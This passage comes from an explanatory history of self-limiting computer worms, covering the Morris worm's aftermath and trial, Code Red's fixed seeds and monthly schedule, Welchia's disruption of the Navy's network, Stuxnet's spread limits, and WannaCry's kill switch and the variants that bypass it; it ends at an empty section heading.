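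People got around the failures with phone calls, the Usenet discussion network and a mailing list that Spafford set up on Thursday. Most of these contacts were personal. About 50 people met at the National Computer Security Center on 8 November and concluded that the worm had been stopped so quickly almost entirely because Unix experts knew one another. They recommended a permanent crisis centre. After a separate break-in on 29 November caused more confusion, the government's research agency DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to fill this role.

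Most machines were back on the Internet by 8 November, but more than three weeks after the outbreak, some sites still did not trust their systems enough to reconnect. Monitors kept recording infection attempts until early December, apparently from a small number of remaining copies of the worm.

### The figure of 6,000 machines

Accounts of the worm often say that it infected 6,000 machines, or about a tenth of the Internet. That figure began as a guess about MIT. On Thursday night, two MIT officials, James Bruce and Jeff Schiller, told a Boston television crew that the Internet had 60,000 hosts and estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis, whose colleagues had supplied the estimate, called it "a pure guess", though one that seemed reasonable at the time.

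Applying MIT's 10 percent to the whole network gives 6,000 machines. Some reporters explained this calculation, but others wrote that the worm had hit at least 6,000, presenting a rough guess as a minimum.

Even a careful count at MIT would have been a poor basis for the calculation, because sites used such different machines. Ohio State University had no infections because all its known machines were of types the worm could not infect. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 infection attempts in twelve hours but had no susceptible machines. The worm infected between a third and a half of the more than 120 machines at one centre of the research institute SRI. Nobody knew how large the vulnerable population was across the whole Internet.

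Spafford later wrote that the worm had affected less than 5 percent of the machines, which would be fewer than 3,000. He does not say how he arrived at this, and a report from Stanford casts some doubt on it. According to that report, the worm reached most of the campus's Unix machines, and a figure of about 2,500 appears beside the claim. This may be the number of machines on campus, but if it is the number infected, Stanford alone would account for nearly all of Spafford's maximum.

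An exact count of affected machines was probably impossible by the time people wanted one. The worm deleted its own files, a restart erased it from memory, and many sites kept too few logs or discarded them too soon. "Affected" is also vague, because the worm's small first program ran on some machines that could not run the rest of it, and slowed them down without infecting them. Spafford elsewhere uses the word "thousands", which is about as precise as the evidence allows.

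### Did the fault give the worm away?

Eichin and Rochlis considered the faulty check critical to the worm's "failure", because reinfection drove up the load until people noticed and fought back. Spafford agreed that the worm's multiplication was why people spotted it so soon. Events at Berkeley support this view, since the load drew attention to the gateway there and Berkeley produced the first repairs.

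A single copy would have been much harder to see. The worm gave itself the name of the standard Unix command interpreter, which ran on these machines all the time. About every three minutes it replaced itself with a fresh process, so that no process seemed to have been running for long, and it slept between attacks. Its probes did leave odd messages in some system logs, but the Media Lab's logs contained a few similar messages from the week before, and nobody seems to have paid them any attention.

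The load also delayed the response it had provoked, by keeping Spafford from reading the mail that explained it and helping to hold up Sudduth's warning. Duplicates also made each host spread the worm faster, which gave defenders less time. A worm with a working check would have spread more slowly and done far less harm on each machine, but it might have gone unnoticed for longer and reached more of them. Because the worm was meant to be both widespread and secret, a working limit on copies per host would have suited its author well, but it would not have helped an administrator who wanted to remove the worm altogether.

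### The conviction

The *New York Times* named Morris as the worm's creator on 5 November. Cornell suspended him for at least a year, and federal prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The provision they used covered anyone who intentionally accessed a "federal interest computer" without authorization and, by altering information or preventing authorized use, caused losses of $1,000 or more within a year. Estimates of the cost of dealing with the worm ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. A jury found Morris guilty. In May 1990 the trial court fined him $10,050 and put him on probation for three years, during which he had to work 400 hours for the community and pay for his own supervision.

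On appeal, Morris argued that he had at most exceeded his authorized access, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and was allowed to send mail and finger requests to other machines. The Second Circuit answered that he had used holes in both services to enter other computers, which was nothing like their intended purpose, and that the worm had also guessed passwords on machines where he had no account.

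His other argument was that the government had to prove he had intended to keep people from using their computers, as well as to gain access to them. The judges compared the statute with its 1984 predecessor, which had required knowledge for both the access and the harm. In the new provision, Congress had used the word "intentionally" only once, next to the access. The judges concluded that the requirement of intent did not extend to the damage, and on 7 March 1991 the Second Circuit upheld the conviction. Because Morris had meant the worm to enter other people's machines, his intention to leave only one copy on each was no defence.

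## Expiry dates and copy counters in Code Red, Welchia and Stuxnet

The Morris worm checked for duplicates but had no date on which it would stop. Three later worms had stop dates. Code Red stopped infecting new hosts on the 20th of each month and started again on the 1st. Welchia, which removed another worm from the machines it entered, was set to delete itself on 1 January 2004. Stuxnet, built to sabotage industrial equipment, had an expiry date in June 2012 and a copy counter on the USB drives it infected. Code Red and Welchia stopped on schedule on most hosts, but by then Code Red had infected most of the machines it could reach and Welchia had brought a large military network close to a standstill. Stuxnet had spread to about 100,000 hosts almost two years before its expiry date.

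### Code Red's accidental limit

Code Red infected machines running IIS, Microsoft's web server software, through a flaw that the security firm eEye disclosed on 18 June 2001. Microsoft released a patch on 26 June. The worm appeared on 12 July and spread slowly at first, apparently because of a mistake in how it chose its targets.

Each copy used a random number generator to make lists of addresses to probe. The generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same list. *Code-Red*, a 2002 study by Moore, Shannon and claffy from the Internet research group CAIDA, reports that each copy ran a hundred parallel searches, each with its own fixed seed. Every infected host therefore worked through the same hundred lists from the beginning.

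A new copy tried addresses that older copies had already tried, so it found only machines that already had the worm or could not catch it. Only the copies furthest along the lists reached new hosts. In the growth equation, each infected host adds to the rate of new infections, but here extra hosts added almost nothing to that rate, so the number of infected hosts grew roughly linearly. Moore and colleagues measured about 11 probes a second from each host infected by the later version. At that rate, one host would need more than twelve years to try every Internet address, and a hundred thousand hosts with the same lists would hardly be faster.

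The fixed seeds also made the worm easy to recognise. CAIDA monitored a block of addresses that made up 1/256 of the Internet's total, and infected hosts all probed the same 23 addresses in it. The first three hosts to do so were not on any of the worm's lists, so Moore and colleagues believe that someone broke into them and planted the worm. Two seemed to be in the United States and one in China, but these locations did not identify the worm's author.

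The mistake helped the worm in one respect. Code Red existed only in a machine's memory, so a restart removed it. But every infected machine was necessarily on the lists, and each new copy of the worm started those lists from the top, so a restarted machine that still lacked the patch was likely to be infected again.

### The corrected version

At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, a variant with a random seed began to spread. Moore and colleagues describe it as otherwise identical to the first version. Each copy now tried a different list of addresses, which removed a limit that the worm's author had probably never intended. The worm infected more than 359,000 hosts in under fourteen hours, with a peak of over 2,000 new hosts a minute. At 11 probes a second each, that many hosts would together send as many probes as there are Internet addresses every 18 minutes.

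The worm also disrupted devices it could not infect. CAIDA lists routers, switches, modems and printers with web interfaces, which crashed or restarted when an infected machine tried to send them a copy.

The figure of 359,000 is a count of addresses that sent at least two probes to machines that did not exist. It is a reasonable estimate of infected machines for a single day, but over longer periods such counts are far too high because many providers give a machine a new address each time it connects. Between 2 and 16 August, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses sending out the worm, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes.

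### A calendar that started again

Both versions read the date from the host's clock and followed the same monthly schedule.

| Days of the month | What each copy did |
|---|---|
| 1 to 19 | Probed addresses and infected vulnerable hosts |
| 20 to 28 | Flooded the White House's web server with traffic |
| 29 to the end | Nothing |

Code Red's schedule ended the July outbreak, and most infected hosts stopped probing in the last hour before midnight UTC on 19 July. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, write that the worm would otherwise have infected more hosts, though growth was already slowing. It was running out of vulnerable machines, so the cutoff probably saved only a small share of them from infection. The cutoff was more useful to people trying to repair their machines. There were so many probes on 19 July that many hosts were infected while someone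 was installing the patch, and the cutoff gave their owners twelve quieter days to finish.

Few administrators patched their servers before Code Red was due to restart. From 24 July, CAIDA tested a random sample of 10,000 of the infected hosts each day to see whether they still had the flaw. Until the end of the month, the number with the patch rose by an average of only 1.5 percent a day, despite wide news coverage of the worm's expected return. On 30 July, a contributor to *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm*, a discussion on the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) mailing list, predicted 100,000 to 300,000 infected machines within a few hours of the restart. The programmer Steve Gibson warned on his site, GRC, that exponential growth would resume as soon as the servers' clocks changed from the 31st to the 1st.

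They were right, and by midnight on 1 August CAIDA had counted about 275,000 addresses spreading the worm. About 32 percent of the hosts infected in July had the patch by then, which left some 244,000 vulnerable. The second outbreak seems to have infected most of these, along with some hosts that the first had missed. The patched share rose quickly only after that, to 64 percent. It varied widely between countries. On 14 August almost two-thirds of the infected hosts in the United Kingdom had the patch, compared with 13 percent in China.

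Many owners may not have known that the warnings applied to them. The number of active hosts rose sharply at about 8 am local time and fell as people went home, although web servers normally run all night. Moore and colleagues suspected that these hosts were office computers whose users did not realise Windows was running a web server in the background.

The attack on the White House was easy to disable because the worm sent its traffic to the server's numeric address instead of its name, and it first checked that something at that address was responding. Moore and Shannon concluded that the Internet had "dodged a bullet", more through luck than diligence.

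### Hosts with wrong clocks

The worm's schedule depended on the clocks of the infected machines. Moore and colleagues note that the worm used the system clock, but they do not examine or count hosts whose clocks were wrong. Their effect follows from the worm's design. A host whose clock showed any date from the 1st to the 19th kept probing after the cutoff. When it infected a host with a correct clock, the new copy read the true date and did not spread. Hosts with wrong clocks could therefore preserve the worm for the rest of July without causing an outbreak. From midnight on 1 August, every host with a correct clock that they infected began to spread the worm at once.

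Code Red survived the cutoff because some infected hosts had the wrong date, and it came back every month for some time afterwards. In principle, one such host is enough to restart the spread if it is connected. A date check that works on 99.9 percent of 359,000 hosts still leaves 359 of them probing.

CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw, had an ordinary expiry date. It appeared on 4 August and shut down as programmed on 1 October. It installed a back door on each host that let anyone who knew of it run programs there, and by September another worm, Nimda, was scanning for those back doors. The expiry date stopped CodeRedII from spreading but did not remove the back doors.

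### Welchia and the Navy's network

Welchia, also called Nachi, appeared in August 2003, about a week after the Blaster worm. Both got into Windows machines through the same flaw in the Remote Procedure Call service. Welchia deleted Blaster, then tried to download Microsoft's patch, install it and restart the machine.

The best-documented outage was on the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, which the contractor EDS ran for the United States Navy. In Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003), a Navy statement puts the start of the attack at 3:05 pm on what was Monday 18 August. Accounts of its severity differ:

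- Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services on 50,000 PCs came nearly to a standstill. The network had 96,815 users at the time.
- Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, passed on a press report that three-quarters of the network was unusable.
- Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) quotes an EDS spokesman who spoke of "intermittent problems" in connecting to outside networks, and adds that people could still use the programs on their own PCs.

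The milder account comes partly from the contractor responsible for the network, but it is compatible with the other two if Welchia clogged the connections and left the PCs working. Route Fifty reports only thousands of infected machines, so each one was slowing down many others.

Welchia did little for the Navy in return. The Navy's antivirus software had already kept Blaster out, so Welchia had nothing to remove. The Navy also had Microsoft's patch, which had been available for a month, but was testing it first because earlier patches had caused problems. It had planned to install the patch that same week. Captain Chris Christopher, a deputy director of the network, said afterwards that he wished they had done so two days earlier. The delay for testing had left the network exposed to Welchia, but Welchia would also have installed the patch on machines where the Navy had deliberately held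 it back.

OODA Loop, summarising press reports, names Air Canada among the worm's other victims. Smarter MSP, a vendor's blog, adds that the airline had to check passengers in by hand and that the worm disrupted visa processing at the State Department. The blog gets the worm's name wrong, so it is weak support for those details.

Sources give two explanations for the traffic. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* blames the downloads, because many PCs on one company network might fetch the patch at once. Smarter MSP blames the search for new hosts, in which each copy sent pings, short messages that check whether a machine is there. Network operators' experience supports the second explanation, at least for Internet providers. In NANOG (2004), one operator writes that Welchia had been "killing" his company's dial-up equipment until the company blocked pings of the size the worm sent. Inside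 a large organisation, both could have contributed.

### Did the copies delete themselves?

On 16 January 2004, another operator in the same NANOG discussion wrote that Welchia was "basically dead". He said that before its expiry date, the worm had accounted for about half of all incoming flows (single exchanges between two machines) on his network. Pings had since returned to their pre-worm level, and he had heard similar reports from elsewhere.

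This is good evidence that the expiry date stopped most of the traffic, since nothing else would explain such a fall within about two weeks of the date. It does not show that every copy erased itself, because the operator measured traffic on only one network, where a few hosts with slow clocks would not have shown up. Wrong clocks mattered less than they had for Code Red. A Welchia host with a slow clock could go on infecting others, but any copy on a correctly dated host would expire, and no later date would start it spreading again.

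The expiry date did not prevent the harm, though. Welchia disrupted the Navy on its first day there, more than four months before it was due to expire. Each host it patched left fewer vulnerable machines to find, yet its copies apparently kept searching at full volume until January. Limiting how many pings each copy could send, or having the worm expire after a few days, would have addressed the problem more directly, but the worm would have reached fewer machines.

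Welchia's expiry date did not prevent the release of new variants. A comment in Slashdot's *Slate On Worms That Plug Security Holes* reproduces an antivirus description of one, Nachi.B, which also tried to remove two versions of Mydoom. Mydoom first spread in late January 2004, so Nachi.B must have come out after the original Welchia had expired.

### The argument over helpful worms

People proposed worms that fight other worms or install patches both long before Welchia and after it. Such worms have several names, including anti-worms, predators and nematodes. Dave Aitel of the security firm Immunity demonstrated a framework called Nematode for building "controlled" worms and predicted that businesses would use them to save money on network security.

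The main argument for helpful worms is that people are slow to patch. In CAIDA's survey, about two-thirds of the hosts infected in July still had the flaw when Code Red returned. A helpful worm would reach machines whose owners had never heard of the problem. One reader who replied to Schneier's *Benevolent Worms* (2008) thought such worms could be the lesser of two evils.

*Good Worms and Human Rights* (2006) describes a worm for testing Internet censorship in countries such as China, where people may endanger themselves by running such tests. The paper argues that self-replication is essential here, in reply to the old objection that a program without it could do the same job. The objection applies more strongly to Welchia, since Microsoft was already offering the patch to anyone who asked for it. But the censorship worm would presumably shift some of the danger to the owners of infected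 machines, who would seem to be looking up forbidden sites and would not know why.

Most specialists who wrote about defensive worms opposed them. Nicholas Weaver, a worm researcher at Berkeley, thought the Navy's outage should be the "final nail in the coffin" for the idea. Proposals continued, however, and three years later he and Dan Ellis argued against several of them in *White worms don't work* (2006). The security writer Bruce Schneier focused on control in *Benevolent Worms* (2005). He pointed out that administrators who distribute software automatically already know what it is like to break hundreds of machines at the press of a button. They can at least stop the distribution when they notice the problem, but they could not stop a self-propagating fix. Schneier also thought that patching was fundamentally a human problem and that a worm was the wrong kind of remedy for it.

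Schneier's readers also raised objections about trust. One argued that if security products let helpful worms through, an attacker could disguise a harmful worm as a helpful one. Another asked, somewhat sarcastically, how anyone was supposed to tell a genuine update from a fake.

An owner's consent would meet several of these objections. The worms at Xerox PARC ran on the company's own machines, and staff could shut down all the worms with one message. But an organisation with that much control over its computers can usually patch them from a central server, so it has little need for a worm. The need is greatest on machines that nobody looks after, where no one has agreed to the patch or will be on hand if it breaks something. Welchia had a useful purpose, and its expiry date seems to have worked, but it still did the damage that critics of such worms had in mind.

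### Stuxnet's limits

Stuxnet's developers wanted it to reach a small number of machines. According to the security company Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, last revised in February 2011, the worm was meant to sabotage a particular industrial control system, probably in Iran. It altered the code on programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial equipment. Engineers program these controllers from Windows computers that are often not connected to any network, so the worm had to be able to travel on USB drives.

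Stuxnet had several built-in limits on its spread through removable drives. When a drive had infected three computers, the worm deleted its files from the drive. An infected computer could pass the worm to new drives only during the first 21 days after its own infection. No computer infected a drive after 24 June 2012.

The same expiry date applied to installation. Whenever a copy arrived on a computer, by whatever route, it quit if the date in its settings had passed. It also quit if it found a particular value in the Windows registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. Symantec thought this value might mark machines that the worm should leave alone.

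The dossier does not explain why the worm's developers chose these limits. Secrecy is a likely reason, since a drive that carried the worm for years would have given more people a chance to find it.

### Why three computers per drive is not a small number

Like a counter that each copy keeps for itself, Stuxnet's limited each drive but not the number of drives. Suppose that a worm travels only by USB drive, with one drive infected per computer and three new computers per drive. After *g* rounds the total is

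1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^*g* = (3^(*g*+1) − 1)/2

which is 88,573 after ten rounds and 265,720 after eleven.

If each infected computer infects an average of *d* drives, it leads to 3*d* more infected computers, and the worm grows exponentially when *d* is greater than one-third.

| Drives infected per computer (*d*) | New computers per infected computer | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
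| 1/4 | 0.75 | 3 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 21 | 171 |
| 1 | 3 | 364 | 88,573 |
| 2 | 6 | 9,331 | about 73 million |

The table assumes that every drive infects three new computers, though uninfected computers become harder to find as the worm spreads. Under these assumptions, the counter stops the worm from growing only where people seldom use USB drives. A limit of one infection per drive would have raised the threshold for growth from one-third of a drive per computer to one drive per computer.

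The 21-day window keeps *d* down, because a computer infects no drives if none are plugged into it during those three weeks. But engineers who move files by USB drive every day will easily use one in that time. The window also does little to slow the worm. If every computer took the full three weeks to infect a drive, and every drive was then plugged into its three computers immediately, eleven rounds would take 231 days.

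### Routes that the counter did not cover

Stuxnet had other ways to spread, and the counter applied to none of them.

| Route | Counter | Closing date of its own |
|---|---|---|
| USB drives | Three computers per drive | 24 June 2012 |
| Flaw in the Windows print service | None | 1 June 2011 |
| Flaw in the Windows Server service | None | 1 January 2030 |
| Shared network folders | None | None given |
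| Servers running Siemens's WinCC database | None | None given |
| Project files for Siemens's Step 7 software | None | None given |

The check at installation largely prevented the 2030 date from prolonging the worm's spread. A host could keep sending copies through that flaw after June 2012, but each copy would quit on arrival if the receiving machine's clock was right.

The lack of counters on the worm's other routes mattered more. A drive could bring the worm to a new office network, where it could then infect every vulnerable machine without using any more of the drive's allowance. Suppose that each network has 20 such machines and sends out one infected drive, which infects one computer on each of three new networks. The total number of infected machines then passes 100,000 in the eighth round instead of the eleventh. The worm could also spread through project files, which engineers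 at different companies exchange for work. It started when someone opened an infected project.

Symantec could trace how Stuxnet actually spread because each copy carried a log of the computers it had passed through, with the time of each infection. Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* explains that the company at first had too few samples to learn much from these logs, but had 3,280 by February 2011. Their logs recorded about 12,000 infections, all of which led back to ten initial infections at five organisations between June 2009 and May 2010.

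The ten initial infections spread very unequally. The version that the attackers released in March 2010 accounted for 69 percent of the recorded infections, or about 8,300, although they had aimed it at only one organisation. An almost identical version in April spread less, despite starting from five initial infections. Symantec suggests that the March version may have reached a department with weaker security, but warns that its samples were a small and perhaps unrepresentative share of the total. In one cluster that Symantec examined closely, most computers seemed to have infected only one other. It attributed this partly to the worm's own limits but mainly to the missing samples.

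The figure of 100,000 hosts comes from Symantec. From 20 July 2010 it monitored traffic to the two servers that infected machines contacted for instructions, and by 29 September it had seen about 100,000 of these machines. Roughly 60 percent were in Iran, and the rest were in more than 150 other countries. The true number was probably higher, because Symantec could not count machines with no Internet connection, the kind Stuxnet targeted. From 22 August it also missed new infections in Iran, probably because Iran had blocked connections to the servers.

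### How it got out

Symantec attributes Stuxnet's spread beyond the five organisations to their dealings with partners. The logs support this, since the 12,000 infections involved 1,800 different network domain names. The dossier suggests that the attackers may have started with contractors who had access to the plant. If so, the worm started outside the plant, and much of its wider spread may have come from those companies without passing through it.

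Press reports in 2012, which relied on unnamed officials, gave a different account. According to them, the worm was inside Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz when a programming error let it onto an engineer's computer, and it spread outside the plant after he took the computer away and connected it to the Internet.

In the press version, a mistake broke a limit that would otherwise have kept the worm in the plant, whereas in Symantec's account the worm spread by its built-in methods and the limits were too weak to contain it. The dossier's evidence is stronger because it consists of records from the worm itself, and its account doesn't need a programming error to explain the spread. But the dossier identifies the five organisations only by letters and traces only the infections for which Symantec had samples, so some copies could also have left from the plant.

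Symantec calls Stuxnet's infections outside its target unintentional side effects, but also says the attackers may have accepted them in order to reach a computer with no network connection. If so, Stuxnet may not have been runaway in the sense of making more copies than its makers would tolerate, although the spread helped expose it.

The expiry date did not limit the attackers either, because they could release a new version with a later one. Stuxnet 0.5, an earlier version, had a stop date of 4 July 2009. On 22 June, the attackers compiled a new version, from a series with a stop date of June 2012. They could also send new code to any infected machine that reached their servers, and machines on a local network passed newer versions to one another. In principle, the attackers could have used this to change the worm's limits or stop it. After the worm became public in the summer of 2010,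 defenders redirected the two server addresses, so the attackers could no longer send orders to the infected machines, including an order to stop.

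## WannaCry and the web address that stopped it

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began to spread through Windows computers, encrypting their files and demanding payment to restore them. It reached more than 200,000 machines. Each copy first tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and quit if it got a response. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address that day to track the infections, and learned some hours later that he had stopped the outbreak. The address worked as a stop switch only for copies that could reach it and were programmed to quit when it responded. By late 2018 nearly every copy that the security company Sophos caught trying to spread was a variant that kept running whether or not the address responded.

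### How the worm spread

WannaCry infected computers through a flaw in SMB, the protocol Windows uses to share files. The attack method, EternalBlue, allegedly came from the US National Security Agency, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017. Microsoft had already released a patch on 14 March, 59 days before the outbreak.

Peter Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock*, a Sophos study, describes how the worm spread. An infected computer tried to connect to other machines on its own network and at random addresses across the Internet. It skipped machines that already had the worm and installed and started a copy on any other vulnerable machine, without anyone having to open a file. The new copy tried to reach the web address. If it got no answer, it began attacking more machines and unpacked a second program, which encrypted the user's files and demanded $300 in Bitcoin.

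More than 97 percent of Sophos's detections at the time came from Windows 7, for which the patch was available, though many people blamed Windows XP, an old system that Microsoft no longer supported. The patch kept the worm out of a clean machine but did not stop an infected one from attacking others.

### The National Health Service

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which covers England, found that WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other local services. The worm locked staff out of their devices in 34 of those trusts, as well as in 595 general practices and eight other organisations.

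NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments. Because that count left out repeat outpatient visits, NHS England estimated the total at about 19,494. At least 139 patients had an urgent referral for possible cancer cancelled, and five trusts had to send emergency patients to other hospitals. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients, and health officials told the auditors that no NHS organisation had paid the ransom.

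The other 46 trusts reported disruption but no infection, though some had a few infected devices. Some had shut down email and other systems as a precaution because they had received no central advice in time. Others relied on records or systems shared with an infected trust. As in 1988, sites that turned off their email cut themselves off from instructions. On 14 May national bodies emailed every trust advising against paying the ransom, but the message did not always arrive. Staff shared information on their own phones instead, partly through WhatsApp.

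NHS Digital, which ran the service's national computer systems, had asked trusts on 17 March and again on 28 April to install the patch. It could not compel them to do so, and nobody formally checked whether they had. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7 without the patch. Some of the others, such as MRI scanners with Windows XP built in, were harder to fix because trusts could not update them themselves. The auditors concluded that better management of Internet-facing firewalls would have protected every infected organisation, whether or not it had installed the patch.

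### How Hutchins stopped it

Hutchins writes in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), a post on his blog MalwareTech, that he came home from lunch at about 2:30 pm. By then the worm had been spreading for more than five hours. He obtained a copy, ran it on a test machine, saw it try to contact an unregistered web address and promptly registered that address. The registration cost $10.69, according to a Guardian report quoted by BGR.

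This was routine work for him. In the previous year he had registered several thousand web addresses that malicious programs contacted for instructions, and pointed those addresses at sinkholes to track the infections. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that the practice was so common that someone was bound to register this one.

For a few hours nobody was sure what the registration had done. An analyst at Talos, Cisco's security research group, asked for the copy that Hutchins had just run and could not get it to do anything. At about half past six an employee of Hutchins looked at the code and concluded that registering the address had set off the encryption. Darien Huss of the security firm Proofpoint had concluded that registering it prevented the encryption. Hutchins ran the worm again, and nothing happened. He then changed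 a setting so that his test machine could not reach the address, and the ransomware ran. Since he had changed only the connection to the address, the test showed that Huss was right.

The National Audit Office says that he activated the switch in the evening. By his own account, he registered the address in the afternoon and discovered only in the evening that this had stopped the worm. If he is right, the outbreak may already have been slowing when NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm. Either way, the switch was activated too late for many trusts. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north of England, the Midlands and the east, and NHS England believes this is because the worm reached those regions earlier in the day.

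The emergency stop at Xerox PARC had halted programs that were already running. WannaCry checked the web address when a copy started, so registering the address did not stop copies that had already passed the check. An infected host could still plant a copy on a new machine, but if that machine could reach the address, the copy quit before it attacked any machine. Such infections therefore did not add to the number of hosts spreading the worm, which had to keep rising for the worm to grow exponentially.

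### Why the worm had the check

Only WannaCry's creators know why they made the worm check a web address. Dark Reading's *WannaCry Detections At An All-Time High* identifies them as North Korea's Lazarus group. The first explanation in the press was that they wanted a way to stop the worm themselves, and the check did let them do that by registering the address. But any analyst could find the address in a copy of the worm, which accepted an answer from whoever owned the address. Creators who seriously wanted control over the worm could have required a reply that nobody else could forge.

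Hutchins came to think that the check was a "badly thought out" defence against analysis. Analysts run suspicious programs in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Some sandboxes answer every web request, even to unregistered addresses, so that the program behaves as if it were online. A worm can therefore be written to quit if it gets an answer from an address its author knows to be unregistered, because the answer suggests that the worm is being studied in a sandbox.

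The best evidence for this explanation is that an earlier malicious program, Necurs, made a similar check. It tried five random addresses and quit if all five led to the same place. Registering one address would not have stopped Necurs, because it chose new ones at random. WannaCry used a single fixed address, so registering it made the whole Internet look like a sandbox. The fact that the address was unregistered fits both explanations, since a deliberate stop switch would also have needed an address that did not yet answer.

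Two studies of medical devices, *Know Your Enemy* (2018) and *A New Methodology for Information Security Risk Assessment for Medical Devices* (2020), say that the worm used the address to track infected machines. This is hard to believe because the worm's creators could not have received anything at an address they did not own, and registering it would have stopped the worm.

Mackenzie and Hutchins both consider the sandbox explanation more likely, and the Necurs precedent is a good reason to agree. If they are right, WannaCry's creators never meant to limit its spread, and the worm's most effective limit was a mistake, like the fixed seed in the first version of Code Red.

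### What the switch could not do

The switch did not decrypt files the worm had already encrypted. *Ransomware* (2022), a study of attacks on Windows networks, notes that a decryption tool appeared a week after the outbreak, when victims had already paid, restored their backups or wiped their machines.

The switch also did not protect computers that could not reach the address. If a computer had no Internet connection, the check failed and the worm ran. Disconnecting an infected office from the Internet is a normal way to contain a worm, but here it would have disabled the switch for every computer inside. A security team that blocked the address because it appeared in malicious code would also have disabled the switch. *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2021) cites an analysis suggesting that the worm might still spread among computers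 that reach the Internet through a proxy, an intermediary server.

The address also had to stay online. On the first afternoon, Hutchins's servers came close to their maximum load, partly because a large botnet he had redirected the week before was using up bandwidth. Other people then tried to overload the address on purpose. According to *Know Your Enemy*, they hoped to restart the outbreak and used a botnet built with a variant of Mirai, a program that takes over devices such as cameras and routers.

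The switch also did not clean or patch any computers. Between 15 May and mid-September, the NHS identified 92 more organisations whose systems were contacting the address. Some may have done so as part of their own security work, but others had probably caught the worm after the registration, which kept their computers working. Jamie Hankins, who registered the address with Hutchins, said that it prevented about 60 million "detonations" in June 2019 alone. That is about two million a day, though one machine can cause many of them. In *The WannaCry hangover*, Sophos warned that harmful copies could start to spread again if the registration lapsed.

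### Variants with a new address or no working check

Hutchins warned the day after the outbreak that anyone could remove the check and release the worm again. The first variants to spread kept the check and only changed the address, so researchers could stop them in the same way. Matt Suiche reports in *WannaCry: New Variants Detected!* that he registered a second address, which soon stopped about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading one of these variants. The security company Check Point reports in *WannaCry: New Kill-Switch, New Sinkhole* (2017) that it registered another address on 15 May, and that this address was receiving one connection a second. Researchers did not respond as quickly to every later variant. *Consumer, Commercial and Industrial IoT (In)Security* (2021) reports that one with a changed address halted production at the chipmaker TSMC.

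Suiche also examined a copy whose check did not work. Someone had uploaded it on 14 May to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files. The archive holding its encryption program was damaged, so it could not encrypt anything. Nobody had seen it spreading, and Suiche dismissed it as a false alarm that researchers had uploaded.

In the last three months of 2018, that same file caused 29 percent of all WannaCry detections at Sophos. The company blocked 5,140,172 attempts to infect its customers' machines in that period, involving 12,481 different files. The original worm accounted for only 40 of the attempts, so few that Mackenzie suspected someone was running tests. He obtained 2,725 of the files, which accounted for 97.8 percent of the detections. All of them bypassed the kill switch. About half had lost the web address or had the wrong one, and the rest kept running whether or not the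 address responded.

Sophos blocked 4.3 million attempts in August 2019, compared with an average of 1.7 million a month in late 2018. Mackenzie cautions that such totals also depend on how many customers send in reports.

Forty sightings of the original in three months are compatible with 60 million prevented detonations in one, because the two counts covered mostly different copies. Sophos could detect a copy only when it attacked another machine, and a copy that obeyed the switch quit before it attacked anything. The owners of the address saw mainly the copies that Sophos missed, though they may also have counted some variants that still contacted the address and then ignored the answer. Sophos's figures therefore show that the original had almost disappeared from among the copies still spreading, but not how many machines had an original copy that quit each time it started.

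### Selection against obedient copies

Once the address answered, copies that shut down in response could no longer spread from most hosts, while copies that ignored it spread as before. This is a simple form of natural selection. WannaCry did not alter itself as it spread, so people had to create the variants. The changes look like edits to the finished program rather than to its source code, which suggests to Mackenzie that WannaCry's creators did not make them. Each variant then passed its change on to every copy it made, without further human help.

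To see how fast this can work, suppose that every spreading copy starts two new ones and is then cleaned up, and that one host in ten cannot reach the address. The original's new copies spread only from those hosts, so each spreading copy leaves 0.2 spreading successors on average, while a copy of a variant that ignores the check leaves two. Suppose also that the original starts with 100,000 spreading copies and the variant with one.

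| Round | Original | Variant | Variant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 20,000 | 2 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| 4 | 160 | 16 | 9% |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 50% |
| 6 | 6 | 64 | 91% |

The ratio of variant to original grows tenfold every round. In general, if a share *u* of hosts cannot reach the address, the ratio grows by a factor of 1/*u* per round, however fast the worm spreads. A more effective switch therefore causes the copies that ignore it to outnumber the originals sooner. They are still far fewer than the 100,000 copies at the start, so the switch has delayed the worm, but it has no effect on the copies that are left.

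Selection may also explain why the surviving variants encrypt nothing. The archive was damaged in all 2,725 files, and Mackenzie points out that a worm that leaves files alone attracts little attention. A copy that encrypts files alerts the owner, who can then remove it. But common descent could explain the same pattern. The three most frequent files, which caused half the detections, contain the same damaged archive, so they may be harmless only because they came from the same faulty file. The case for selection is stronger for the broken check, because Mackenzie found four different ways of getting past it, which must have come from separate edits.

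The duplicate check gave the broken variants a further advantage. WannaCry skipped any machine that already had a copy, even a damaged one, so the original could not infect a machine with a harmless variant. Mackenzie compares this to a vaccine but firmly advises against relying on it, because a machine that can catch the variant lacks the patch and is vulnerable to much worse attacks.

### Detections in 2025 and 2026

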